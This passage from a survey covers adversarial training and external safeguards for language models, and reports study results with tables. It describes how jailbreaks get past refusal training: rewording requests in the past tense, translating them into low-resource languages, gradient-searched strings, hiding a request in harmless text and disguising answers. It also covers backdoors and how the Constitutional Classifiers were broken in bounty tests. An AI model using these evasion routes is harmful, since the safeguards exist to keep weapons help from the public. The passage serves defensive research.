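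*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) uses a mathematical model to prove that alternating between collecting failures and retraining helps at first, but that progress can stall after only three rounds. A considerably more complex design guarantees more progress.

Results from hate-speech detection, which is closer to safety, are more encouraging. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used trained annotators to create about 40,000 entries over four rounds. Models from later rounds were harder to trick and did better on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for particular weaknesses. So the gains can extend beyond the attacks that produced the data, but comparing later rounds with earlier ones can't show whether the same number of ordinary posts would have helped as much.

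### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that adversarial data depends on the model under attack. Suppose people would ordinarily write input $x$ with probability $W(x)$, and the old model gets it wrong with probability $e(x)$. If the developer keeps only the failures, the collected data follows

$$Q(x) \propto W(x)\,e(x)$$

and contains nothing that the old model always gets right. A new model trained on $Q$ alone may never learn those things, which helps to explain why Kaushik and colleagues saw smaller losses when they mixed in ordinary data.

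People also change what they write once they learn what fools the model. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions asked when something happened, compared with 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, and the bonus for fooling it gave workers a reason to ask about something else.

Such data carries over to other models with varying success. Training ELECTRA on questions written to fool it gave it no advantage on the outside adversarial tests. A newer model reached 85.8% accuracy when trained on Wallace and colleagues' attacks on the updated target and 83.1% when trained on ordinary data, a smaller gap than for the model they had attacked.

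Attackers can also repeat themselves. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each statement resembled the most similar other statement in its collection. The average similarity was 41.9 for attacks on the fixed model, 41.2 for ordinary statements and 39.5 for attacks on the updated model. The differences are small, but attackers evidently tried new approaches after retraining because their old ones stopped working.

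Attack programs also repeat themselves. One kept asking a chatbot about being invisible. Training these programs to attack doesn't necessarily make their attacks more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from the best of its trained attackers were slightly less varied, on average, than those from an untrained model. For this reason, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the range of attacks as well as their success rate. Many variations on one trick would look impressive in a red team's report, but the next model would learn little from them.

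Collecting messages adversarially also changes their topics. Dinan and colleagues had people classify 100 ordinary and 100 adversarial offensive messages without knowing which were which. Bullying made up 60% of the ordinary messages but only 28% of the adversarial ones, while attacks on groups such as ethnic minorities rose from 16% to 25%. The adversarial messages also used more negation and figures of speech, and no swearing. If real abuse consists mostly of crude bullying, these subtler messages are the wrong mixture for training a classifier to detect it.

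Labels may matter even more. All of Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages were offensive, while the harmless examples came from small talk between strangers. A classifier could do well on this data by treating negation or an unusual figure of speech as a sign of abuse. That shortcut would produce the kind of false alarms they found on Wikipedia, where people can argue without insulting one another.

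### Safety training for language models

The same problem appears when developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compared direct harmful requests with jailbreaks as training data for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each safety training set also contained harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The table gives the attack success rates for direct requests, jailbreaks made by the same method as those in the training data, and a separate set of jailbreaks written by people.

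| Safety training | Direct requests | Same kind of jailbreak | Other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

A model trained only on jailbreaks still complied with about a fifth of direct harmful requests, even though these are the easiest kind to recognise. Training only on direct requests gave little protection against the kind of jailbreak tested. Training on both gave close to the best result on every test. Without harmless requests in the training data, the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when trained on the full mixture.

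Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested how much it matters which attacks a model is trained on. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 5,000 jailbreak prompts, sampled 64 answers to each and used three automated judges to find the harmful ones. They kept the 2,388 prompts that worked only some of the time. Then they trained copies of the model on either the half that worked most often or a random half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. For two more copies, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

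| Additional training | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
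| Random jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training only on attacks made the model much harder to jailbreak, but it also made the model refuse about a third of plain harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resembled the attacks reversed much of this over-refusal but lost some of the protection. With these prompts included, choosing the hardest attacks stopped more jailbreaks than choosing attacks at random, but also made the model refuse more of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. A smaller Llama model showed much the same pattern.

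These success rates came from prepared prompts, and nobody designed new attacks against the retrained models. The prompts for the first column also came from the same public collection as the training data. Adversarial data has looked good on this kind of test since 2019, so the result may overstate how well the retrained models would resist a new attacker.

*TRIDENT* (2025) compares seven collections of red-team prompts for training Llama 3.1 8B. Training on any of them made the model safer than no safety training did, and the paper attributes its own collection's better results to more varied prompts. Diao and colleagues also report that training on their automated attacks improves safety. Neither result shows whether training on harmful requests from ordinary users would have worked as well.

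Developers can train safeguards on both adversarial and ordinary data. *AprielGuard* (2025), a model for detecting unsafe content and attacks, was trained on roughly 328,000 examples, about 28% of them adversarial. Some 21,000 of the adversarial examples are written like attacks but are harmless. Even so, about 77% of the adversarial examples are unsafe, compared with 25% of the rest, so an adversarial style remains a strong clue that an example is unsafe.

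No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether attacks or naturally occurring requests are better for training current models. Gupta and colleagues had no group trained on harmful requests from real users, and a language model wrote the direct requests in *WildTeaming at Scale*. A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same number of examples, with one copy trained on attacks, one on real users' requests and one on a mixture of the two. People would then try new attacks on each copy, and researchers would use a sample of ordinary traffic to measure how often it answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones.

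Public chat logs could supply the real requests, but they would also contain attacks. In two such logs, *WildTeaming at Scale* found almost 17,000 prompts that got harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. Many used jailbreak tactics, though nobody had asked the users to attack a model.

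## What does adversarial training achieve?

A collection of attacks starts to go out of date once a developer trains on it, so classical adversarial training searches for new failures in the latest version of the model throughout training.

### The search and the update

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

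Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the right answer to input $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The part to the right of the minimum is $R_{\text{near}}$ with loss in place of harm. The training program works from the inside out:

1. It takes a batch of training examples and holds the model fixed.
2. For each example, it looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. With an image, it calculates how each pixel affects the loss, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the loss worse, pulls back any that have moved further than $S$ allows, and repeats this several times.
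3. It holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them.
4. It moves on to the next batch and searches again, since the updated model may have new weak spots.

If the search for attacks in the second step is poor, the model learns to resist weak attacks, and its training loss underestimates its worst-case loss.

A chatbot has many acceptable answers, so developers usually aim the attack at a particular bad one. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe training on harmful requests $x$, each paired with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The inner search looks for the $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most likely. The update then minimises

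$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right]$$

which makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The last term rewards good answers $y_u$ to ordinary requests $x_u$. Without something like it, a model can do well by refusing everything.

### People as the searchers

People can also do the inner search, as they did in a study by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a toy version of a task in which a single failure would be a catastrophe. One language model was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, blocked the new sentence if it seemed to describe an injury to a character. Any injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

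The researchers trained a first classifier on excerpts from fan fiction and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases of successful attacks, and contractors made another 4,904 with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower that score. Every classifier trained on 166,210 examples, with attacks replacing some of the ordinary ones, so the later classifiers did not benefit from more data.

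| Measure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in randomly sampled story text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Whether adversarial training improved this classifier depends on the framing. Three rounds did not reduce its misses in ordinary stories, but they roughly doubled the time an attacker needs to beat it. A strict worst-case test, which checks only whether any failure exists, would also show no improvement.

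However, the test on ordinary stories was too small to rule out a real change. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have halved the rate without the test detecting it. Both classifiers also missed so few injuries because they were set very cautiously, to block any sentence they estimated had more than about a 0.2% chance of containing one. This did little damage to the stories, because the first model could propose another sentence. Users would probably be much less forgiving of a chatbot that refused a quarter of their harmless questions.

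Redwood later judged the project more harshly and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. The team had wanted a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, and fell well short. A follow-up check showed that the final classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With the cut-off at an ordinary 50% instead of 0.2%, it let through more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, most of which contained injuries. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies.

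Redwood suspected it had made several mistakes. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline injuries, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Much of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier learning to spot signs of an attack rather than getting better at recognising injuries. The classifier was also small, and some of its errors probably came from misunderstanding the story. Redwood therefore treated the result as evidence that adversarial training won't easily produce high reliability, not as proof that it can't work.

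### Making the search affordable

A developer who needs a fresh attack for every example in every batch can't wait 13 minutes for each one. Programs are faster, but text is harder for them to attack than images because they can't change a word slightly, as they can the brightness of a pixel. They have to swap whole tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens. Gradients can suggest promising swaps, but the program still has to run the model to test them.

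R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests when strings found by gradient search are added to them. Each attack takes 2,565 runs of the model and five gradient calculations.

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the model's embeddings instead of searching for text. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model converts each token into before processing it. These numbers can change by any amount, so a program can nudge them in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, just as it would with pixels. Ten runs of the model and ten gradient calculations are enough for an attack. Over a whole training run, this method, called continuous adversarial training, took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

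The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any word, so nobody could type them. Training on them is useful only if the resistance carries over to real text, which it does to some extent. An attacker model that refined its prompts succeeded on 40% of forbidden behaviours against R2D2 and on 10% against a comparable model given continuous adversarial training, though the test covered only 40 behaviours. Training a small model in the same way but without the attacks brought no gain. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It proves, for a simplified model, an upper limit on the error under attacks on real tokens that falls as the changes to the embeddings during training get larger.

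Adversarial training can still make a model more vulnerable to one attack while protecting it against another. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that continuous training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model cut the success rate of gradient search from 58.0% to 19.5%. But the success rate of refinement by an attacker model, which writes ordinary sentences such as fictional scenarios, rose from 11.0% to 31.0%, an increase that a developer who tested only gradient search would have missed.

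Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, make the changes deeper inside the model. They alter its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, at four layers. Their reasoning is that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so an attack there may expose a harmful ability without having to find the words that would trigger it. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they compared ordinary refusal training with a version that added attacks on both embeddings and activations:

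| Training | Gradient search succeeds | Refinement by an attacker model succeeds | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.7% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with both kinds of attack | 0.9% | 3.3% | 61.3% |

The researchers could still jailbreak the last model by hand, although they found it relatively difficult.

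Attacks on activations may be most useful against backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as the odd phrase in the opening example. A search through text is unlikely to find the trigger, and Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor they had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues used attacks on activations to weaken backdoors without knowing the trigger, but they needed at least a vague description of the bad behaviour, which is a limitation. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) says that attacks of this kind steer the model towards too narrow a range of harmful behaviours, and proposes a version that doesn't need a target answer.

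### Why rewording a request works

R2D2 learned to refuse harmful requests followed by strings of optimised characters. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tried a much simpler attack, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. With 20 rewordings per request, the attack's success rate on R2D2 was 98%, compared with 23% for the original requests. On GPT-4o, the rate rose from 1% to 88%. Questions about the future worked almost as well on R2D2, at 94%, so its weakness wasn't specific to the past tense. Under another automated judge, the success rate of past-tense questions on R2D2 was lower, at 56%, but still far higher than for direct requests.

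The training formula helps explain this. R2D2's inner search changes only the characters after a request, so its set $S$ contains no past-tense version of the request. Small changes to embeddings also don't turn one sentence into another. If the training examples lack past-tense requests too, neither the average over examples nor the maximum over $S$ includes the reworded request. The model can then meet its training goal by learning what the examples have in common, which may be their wording rather than their danger.

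Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's refusals in chat depended on how requests were phrased. Most of its training requests were commands. It refused a command to tell a story as well as a command to explain bomb-making, but answered both when the user asked politely.

Fine-tuning can close a known gap in a model's refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, and tested the model on 50 other harmful requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

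Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense still worked on leading models in late 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 requests about topics such as fraud and exam cheating, each written in several tenses and in both English and Hausa. The models gave safe replies to 40.0% of the present-tense requests and 15.6% of the past-tense ones. Part of the difference may be reasonable, because asking how students cheated five years ago can be milder than asking how to cheat tomorrow.

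Translation changes every word of a request, which takes it even further from English training data. In 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that harmful requests succeeded less than 1% of the time in English and about 79% of the time when an attacker could choose among several languages with little text online. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examined the internals of three open models to find out why. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages such as Swahili and Khmer.

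One possible explanation is that the models couldn't tell what the requests meant. To test it, the researchers took the average activations for harmful requests in the widely used languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference gives a direction $v$ inside the model, and each request with activations $a(x)$ then has a harmfulness score:

$$s(x)=a(x)^{\top}v$$

The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in the less common languages, even where the model answered both. But the harmful requests scored lower than their counterparts in English, and many fell below the range associated with refusal. When the researchers added more of $v$ to the activations, the model refused many of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Refusal training had tied refusal to the stronger signal that common languages produce.

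None of those three models had undergone adversarial training, and translation is a less dependable attack than it was in 2023. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translating a single request isn't enough to get past the commercial models it tested, but that spreading the request over a conversation is enough. Attacks in isiXhosa and isiZulu worked much more often when people translated them instead of machines, so some of the apparent safety came from bad machine translation. Said and Sani found that GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, while Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa.

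### Covering more of the language

For Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, these failures show that researchers have worked on the wrong half of the formula. Write $R_{\text{pop}}$ for the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that might naturally lead to harmful answers. A developer has only a finite set of examples, with an average worst-case loss of $R_{\text{emp}}$, and an imperfect search, which finds a smaller loss $\hat R$. The gap between the loss the developer cares about and the loss the training measures is then

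$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R=(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})+(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R)$$

The first bracket is the error from poor coverage of natural language, and the second is the error from an imperfect search. Better attacks reduce only the second error. A past-tense request missing from the examples adds to the first error, no matter how thoroughly the program searches around the examples it has.

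To improve the coverage, the researchers needed many natural prompts that tend to lead to harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which makes it awkward to work back from an answer to a question. A diffusion language model learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can take an answer and fill in a question that might have come before it. Their method, distributional adversarial training, has four steps:

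1. Take harmful requests from a public collection, each with a compliant answer.
2. Have a diffusion model write 1,000 possible prompts for each answer.
3. Try the prompts on the model that needs protection, score its replies, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each answer, or 1,600 in all.
4. Run continuous adversarial training on these prompts.

With $p_{\text{diff}}$ for the diffusion model, training minimises

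$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\,\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}\right]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where the last term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary requests. The method joins the two framings, with an average over natural prompts on the outside and an opponent's choice on the inside.

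Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using a diffusion model's prompts in place of real ones:

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average worst-case loss over the diffusion model's prompts, and the loss must lie between $-M$ and $M$. The proof assumes that, averaged over harmful answers, the diffusion model's distribution of prompts is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a single answer, the two distributions place a share of the probability equal to this distance on different prompts. Moving that share from the lowest possible loss to the highest changes the average loss by $2M$ times the distance. Averaging over answers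 gives the bound.

If $M$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the bound is uninformative because it allows a difference of $2M$, and any two averages between $-M$ and $M$ are at least that close. The researchers give no value for $\varepsilon$, and it would be hard to measure, since nobody has the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers. Their training also departs from the theorem by keeping only the most effective prompts, which no longer follow the diffusion model's distribution. Even if $\varepsilon$ were small, so that the estimate of risk was accurate, the risk itself could still be high.

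The experiments are better evidence for the method. The researchers attacked models to elicit 100 forbidden behaviours from a different collection. The table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B. "Garbled copies" are 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words and odd capitals, and "diffusion prompts" are prompts that a diffusion model wrote in advance. The column for any attack also counts 1,000 repetitions of the plain request.

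| Training | Gradient search | Refinement by an attacker model | Garbled copies | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT (continuous attacks and gradient search) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no inner search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
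| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the success rate for any attack was 18% after distributional training and 75% for the next best method. The results without an inner search support dividing the error into two parts. Wider coverage alone stopped most of the diffusion prompts but left the model vulnerable to garbled copies, while the inner search alone had the opposite effect. Increasing the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour in the training data from one to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

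Almost all of distributional training's advantage over earlier methods, though, is against one kind of attack, the kind used in training. Against gradient search, it did slightly worse than continuous training. The tests also left out past-tense and translated requests, even though failures on these requests motivated the work. The results therefore show that the method closes a large gap left by earlier training, but not yet that it covers natural language in general.

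### The cost in usefulness

The original Llama 3 model answered 165 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only 116 after distributional training. For Qwen2.5, the number fell from 187 to 116. Continuous training also lowered Llama 3's number to 116, but left the model far easier to attack than distributional training did. On Qwen2.5, continuous training left 136 questions answered. Developers can also choose a milder setting. When Hu and colleagues tuned their method so that Llama 3 answered nearly as many harmless questions as the original model, it resisted diffusion prompts about as well as models trained with earlier methods at their usual settings.

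Tests of general knowledge barely show this drawback. After distributional training, Llama's MMLU score went from 63.8% to 63.9% and Qwen's from 78.9% to 77.3%. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such scores can mislead, because researchers usually run these tests without chat formatting, and a model may refuse far more often with it. R2D2 looked useful on knowledge tests and safe in chat, but it was not both useful and safe under the same conditions.

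### A ban on one word

Training could fail because developers can't say precisely what counts as harmful, or because they can't make a model obey even a precise rule. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the first difficulty by counting an answer as unsafe only when it contained the word "purple". They wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and used 285 of them as a test. Before training, three 7-billion-parameter models avoided the word only 11% to 15% of the time.

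After the best ordinary fine-tuning, all three models avoided the word 100% of the time. The researchers then ran a gradient search with full access to the models' internals, and the strings it found reduced this rate to between 0% and 3.5%. They added ten such strings to the training data and retrained the models. The retrained models avoided the word at least 99% of the time on ordinary questions and 100% of the time with new strings made for the earlier versions. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. For one of the three, the attack worked only after the researchers dropped the model's usual chat formatting.

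Someone who tested only the prepared strings would have reported a perfect defence. A distributional test on ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong at any stage after the first fine-tuning. The result is weaker evidence against the full min-max method, because a search that runs throughout training gives the model much stronger attacks to train against than ten strings collected once.

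Even this limited training made attacks harder. On one model, the search needed a string of 20 tokens and 100 steps before any further training, 100 tokens and 500 steps after ordinary fine-tuning, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. Redwood's doubled search times and, on a larger scale, the fall from 100% to 36% in successful attacks on Llama 3 are similar gains. Adversarial training has made the kinds of attacks it searches for slower or less reliable, but it has usually also made models refuse more harmless requests. It has not yet produced a language model that resists an attacker who can search again.

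A simple filter that checked each answer for the banned word would have caught every violation, whatever the attacker had written. Most kinds of harm can't be detected with such a simple check.

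## Can safeguards outside the model stop what training misses?

Simple rules cannot detect some harms, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. To catch these, developers run programs that estimate whether a message or an answer is dangerous, and have staff investigate suspicious accounts. An attacker then has to get past these safeguards as well as the model's own refusals.

### Flagging what looks unusual

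Most filters learn from examples of harm, so they may miss a new kind of attack. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, propose learning only what safe prompts look like and treating anything far from them as a threat. They start from information theory's "typical set", a fairly small region that contains nearly all samples from a distribution. They argue that ordinary prompts occupy such a region and that attacks have to leave it because they work by departing from natural language.

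Their detector, T3, works in five steps:

1. The researchers collect about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public sets of instructions for chatbots.
2. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. Around each safe point, the program draws a ball just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest safe neighbour, so the balls are small where safe prompts are crowded.
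4. For a new prompt, it checks whether the point lands in any ball and counts how many balls contain it. It then draws a ball around the new point, sized by the other new prompts in the batch, and looks for safe prompts inside.
5. This gives four numbers for each embedding model, or 12 in all. A statistical model fitted to the numbers for safe prompts flags any new prompt whose numbers are improbable.

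The table gives results for one of T3's two versions. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm columns give the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

| Source of the harmful text | AUROC | False alarms, T3 | False alarms, best rival |
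|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments on news sites) | 0.97 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.96 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.86 | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.81 | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (questions that sound dangerous) | 0.58 | 87.6% | 73.8% |

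T3 does best on tweets, possibly because of how the test data was chosen. The harmful examples in each test came from the named dataset, such as OffensEval, but the safe ones came from the sets of chatbot instructions that T3 had learned from. On OffensEval, T3 had to separate offensive tweets from polite instructions, which it could do partly by recognising tweets. A fairer test would mix offensive tweets with harmless ones. T3 usually does much worse when the harmful text also consists of requests to a chatbot, although AdvBench is an exception.

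The same problem affects the results in other languages. T3 was trained on English prompts, yet its AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one collection of toxic prompts. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language. But a detector that flagged all non-English text would also separate toxic Japanese from safe English. T3 wasn't relying on language alone, because it scored just as well on toxic English. Measuring how much language contributed would require a test with harmless Japanese prompts.

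The premise that attacks must look unusual is also doubtful. If a share $q$ of messages is harmful, and $p_H$ and $p_S$ are the distributions of harmful and safe messages, then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{q\,p_H(x)}{q\,p_H(x)+(1-q)\,p_S(x)}$$

T3 learns only about $p_S$. A specialist's question may be rare among safe prompts but harmless. A harmful request may also resemble thousands of safe ones, as the past-tense questions that evaded refusal training did.

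The theorems that Ganguly and colleagues prove about their measures don't establish the premise. Under one theorem, if a share $\alpha$ of harmful prompts falls outside the region where safe prompts occur, the first measure will average $1-\alpha$ for harmful prompts instead of 1, given enough safe examples. The size of $\alpha$ depends on the attackers, and it could be close to zero for fluent, ordinary-looking requests. Another theorem covers harmful and safe prompts that share a region but are concentrated in different parts of it. The averages then differ, which can reveal that a batch of prompts has changed but not which prompts are harmful.

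An attacker who knows about T3 can also search for wording that gets the forbidden answer and scores as typical. The embedding models and the safe prompts are public, so the attacker could build a close copy of the detector to practise on. The attack collections in the table are older than T3, so nobody wrote their prompts to evade it.

Anomaly detection can still make an attacker's search harder, especially for attacks that add strings of gibberish. It also needs little compute or data. T3 added less than 6% to running time even when it checked a model's output every 20 tokens, and it needed only about 1,000 safe examples to reach an AUROC of around 0.9. But even T3's best false-alarm rate is high for a filter that blocks messages. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of safe messages will flag about 210 harmless messages for each attack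 it catches. T3 would be more useful as a first screen that passes suspicious messages to a better judge.

### Reading the question and the answer

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that learn from harmful examples, most of them synthetic. The developer writes a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and the kinds to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many prompts and answers of both kinds, and the developer adds versions translated into other languages or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier checks users' messages and another checks the model's answers. Training also includes harmless questions from a contractor, to reduce false alarms. If a new type of attack appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new examples.

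Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak against a prototype safeguard. In this test, that meant one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

Anthropic tested a revised version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. The refusal rate in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

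In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past this system. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

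*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could get a request past the first classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the second classifier did not see. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

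This cost about 50% more than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers added a cheap first stage that checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At each token $t$, it estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t=\sigma(w^{\top}a_t+b)$$

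where $a_t$ stands for the model's activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system then combines its score with the larger classifier's. A false alarm in the first stage therefore costs some computation but doesn't by itself block a user.

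Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions. They counted a break as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
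| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large. The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is also far below what adversarial training of the model itself has usually caused. The evidence that the last system is harder to break is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

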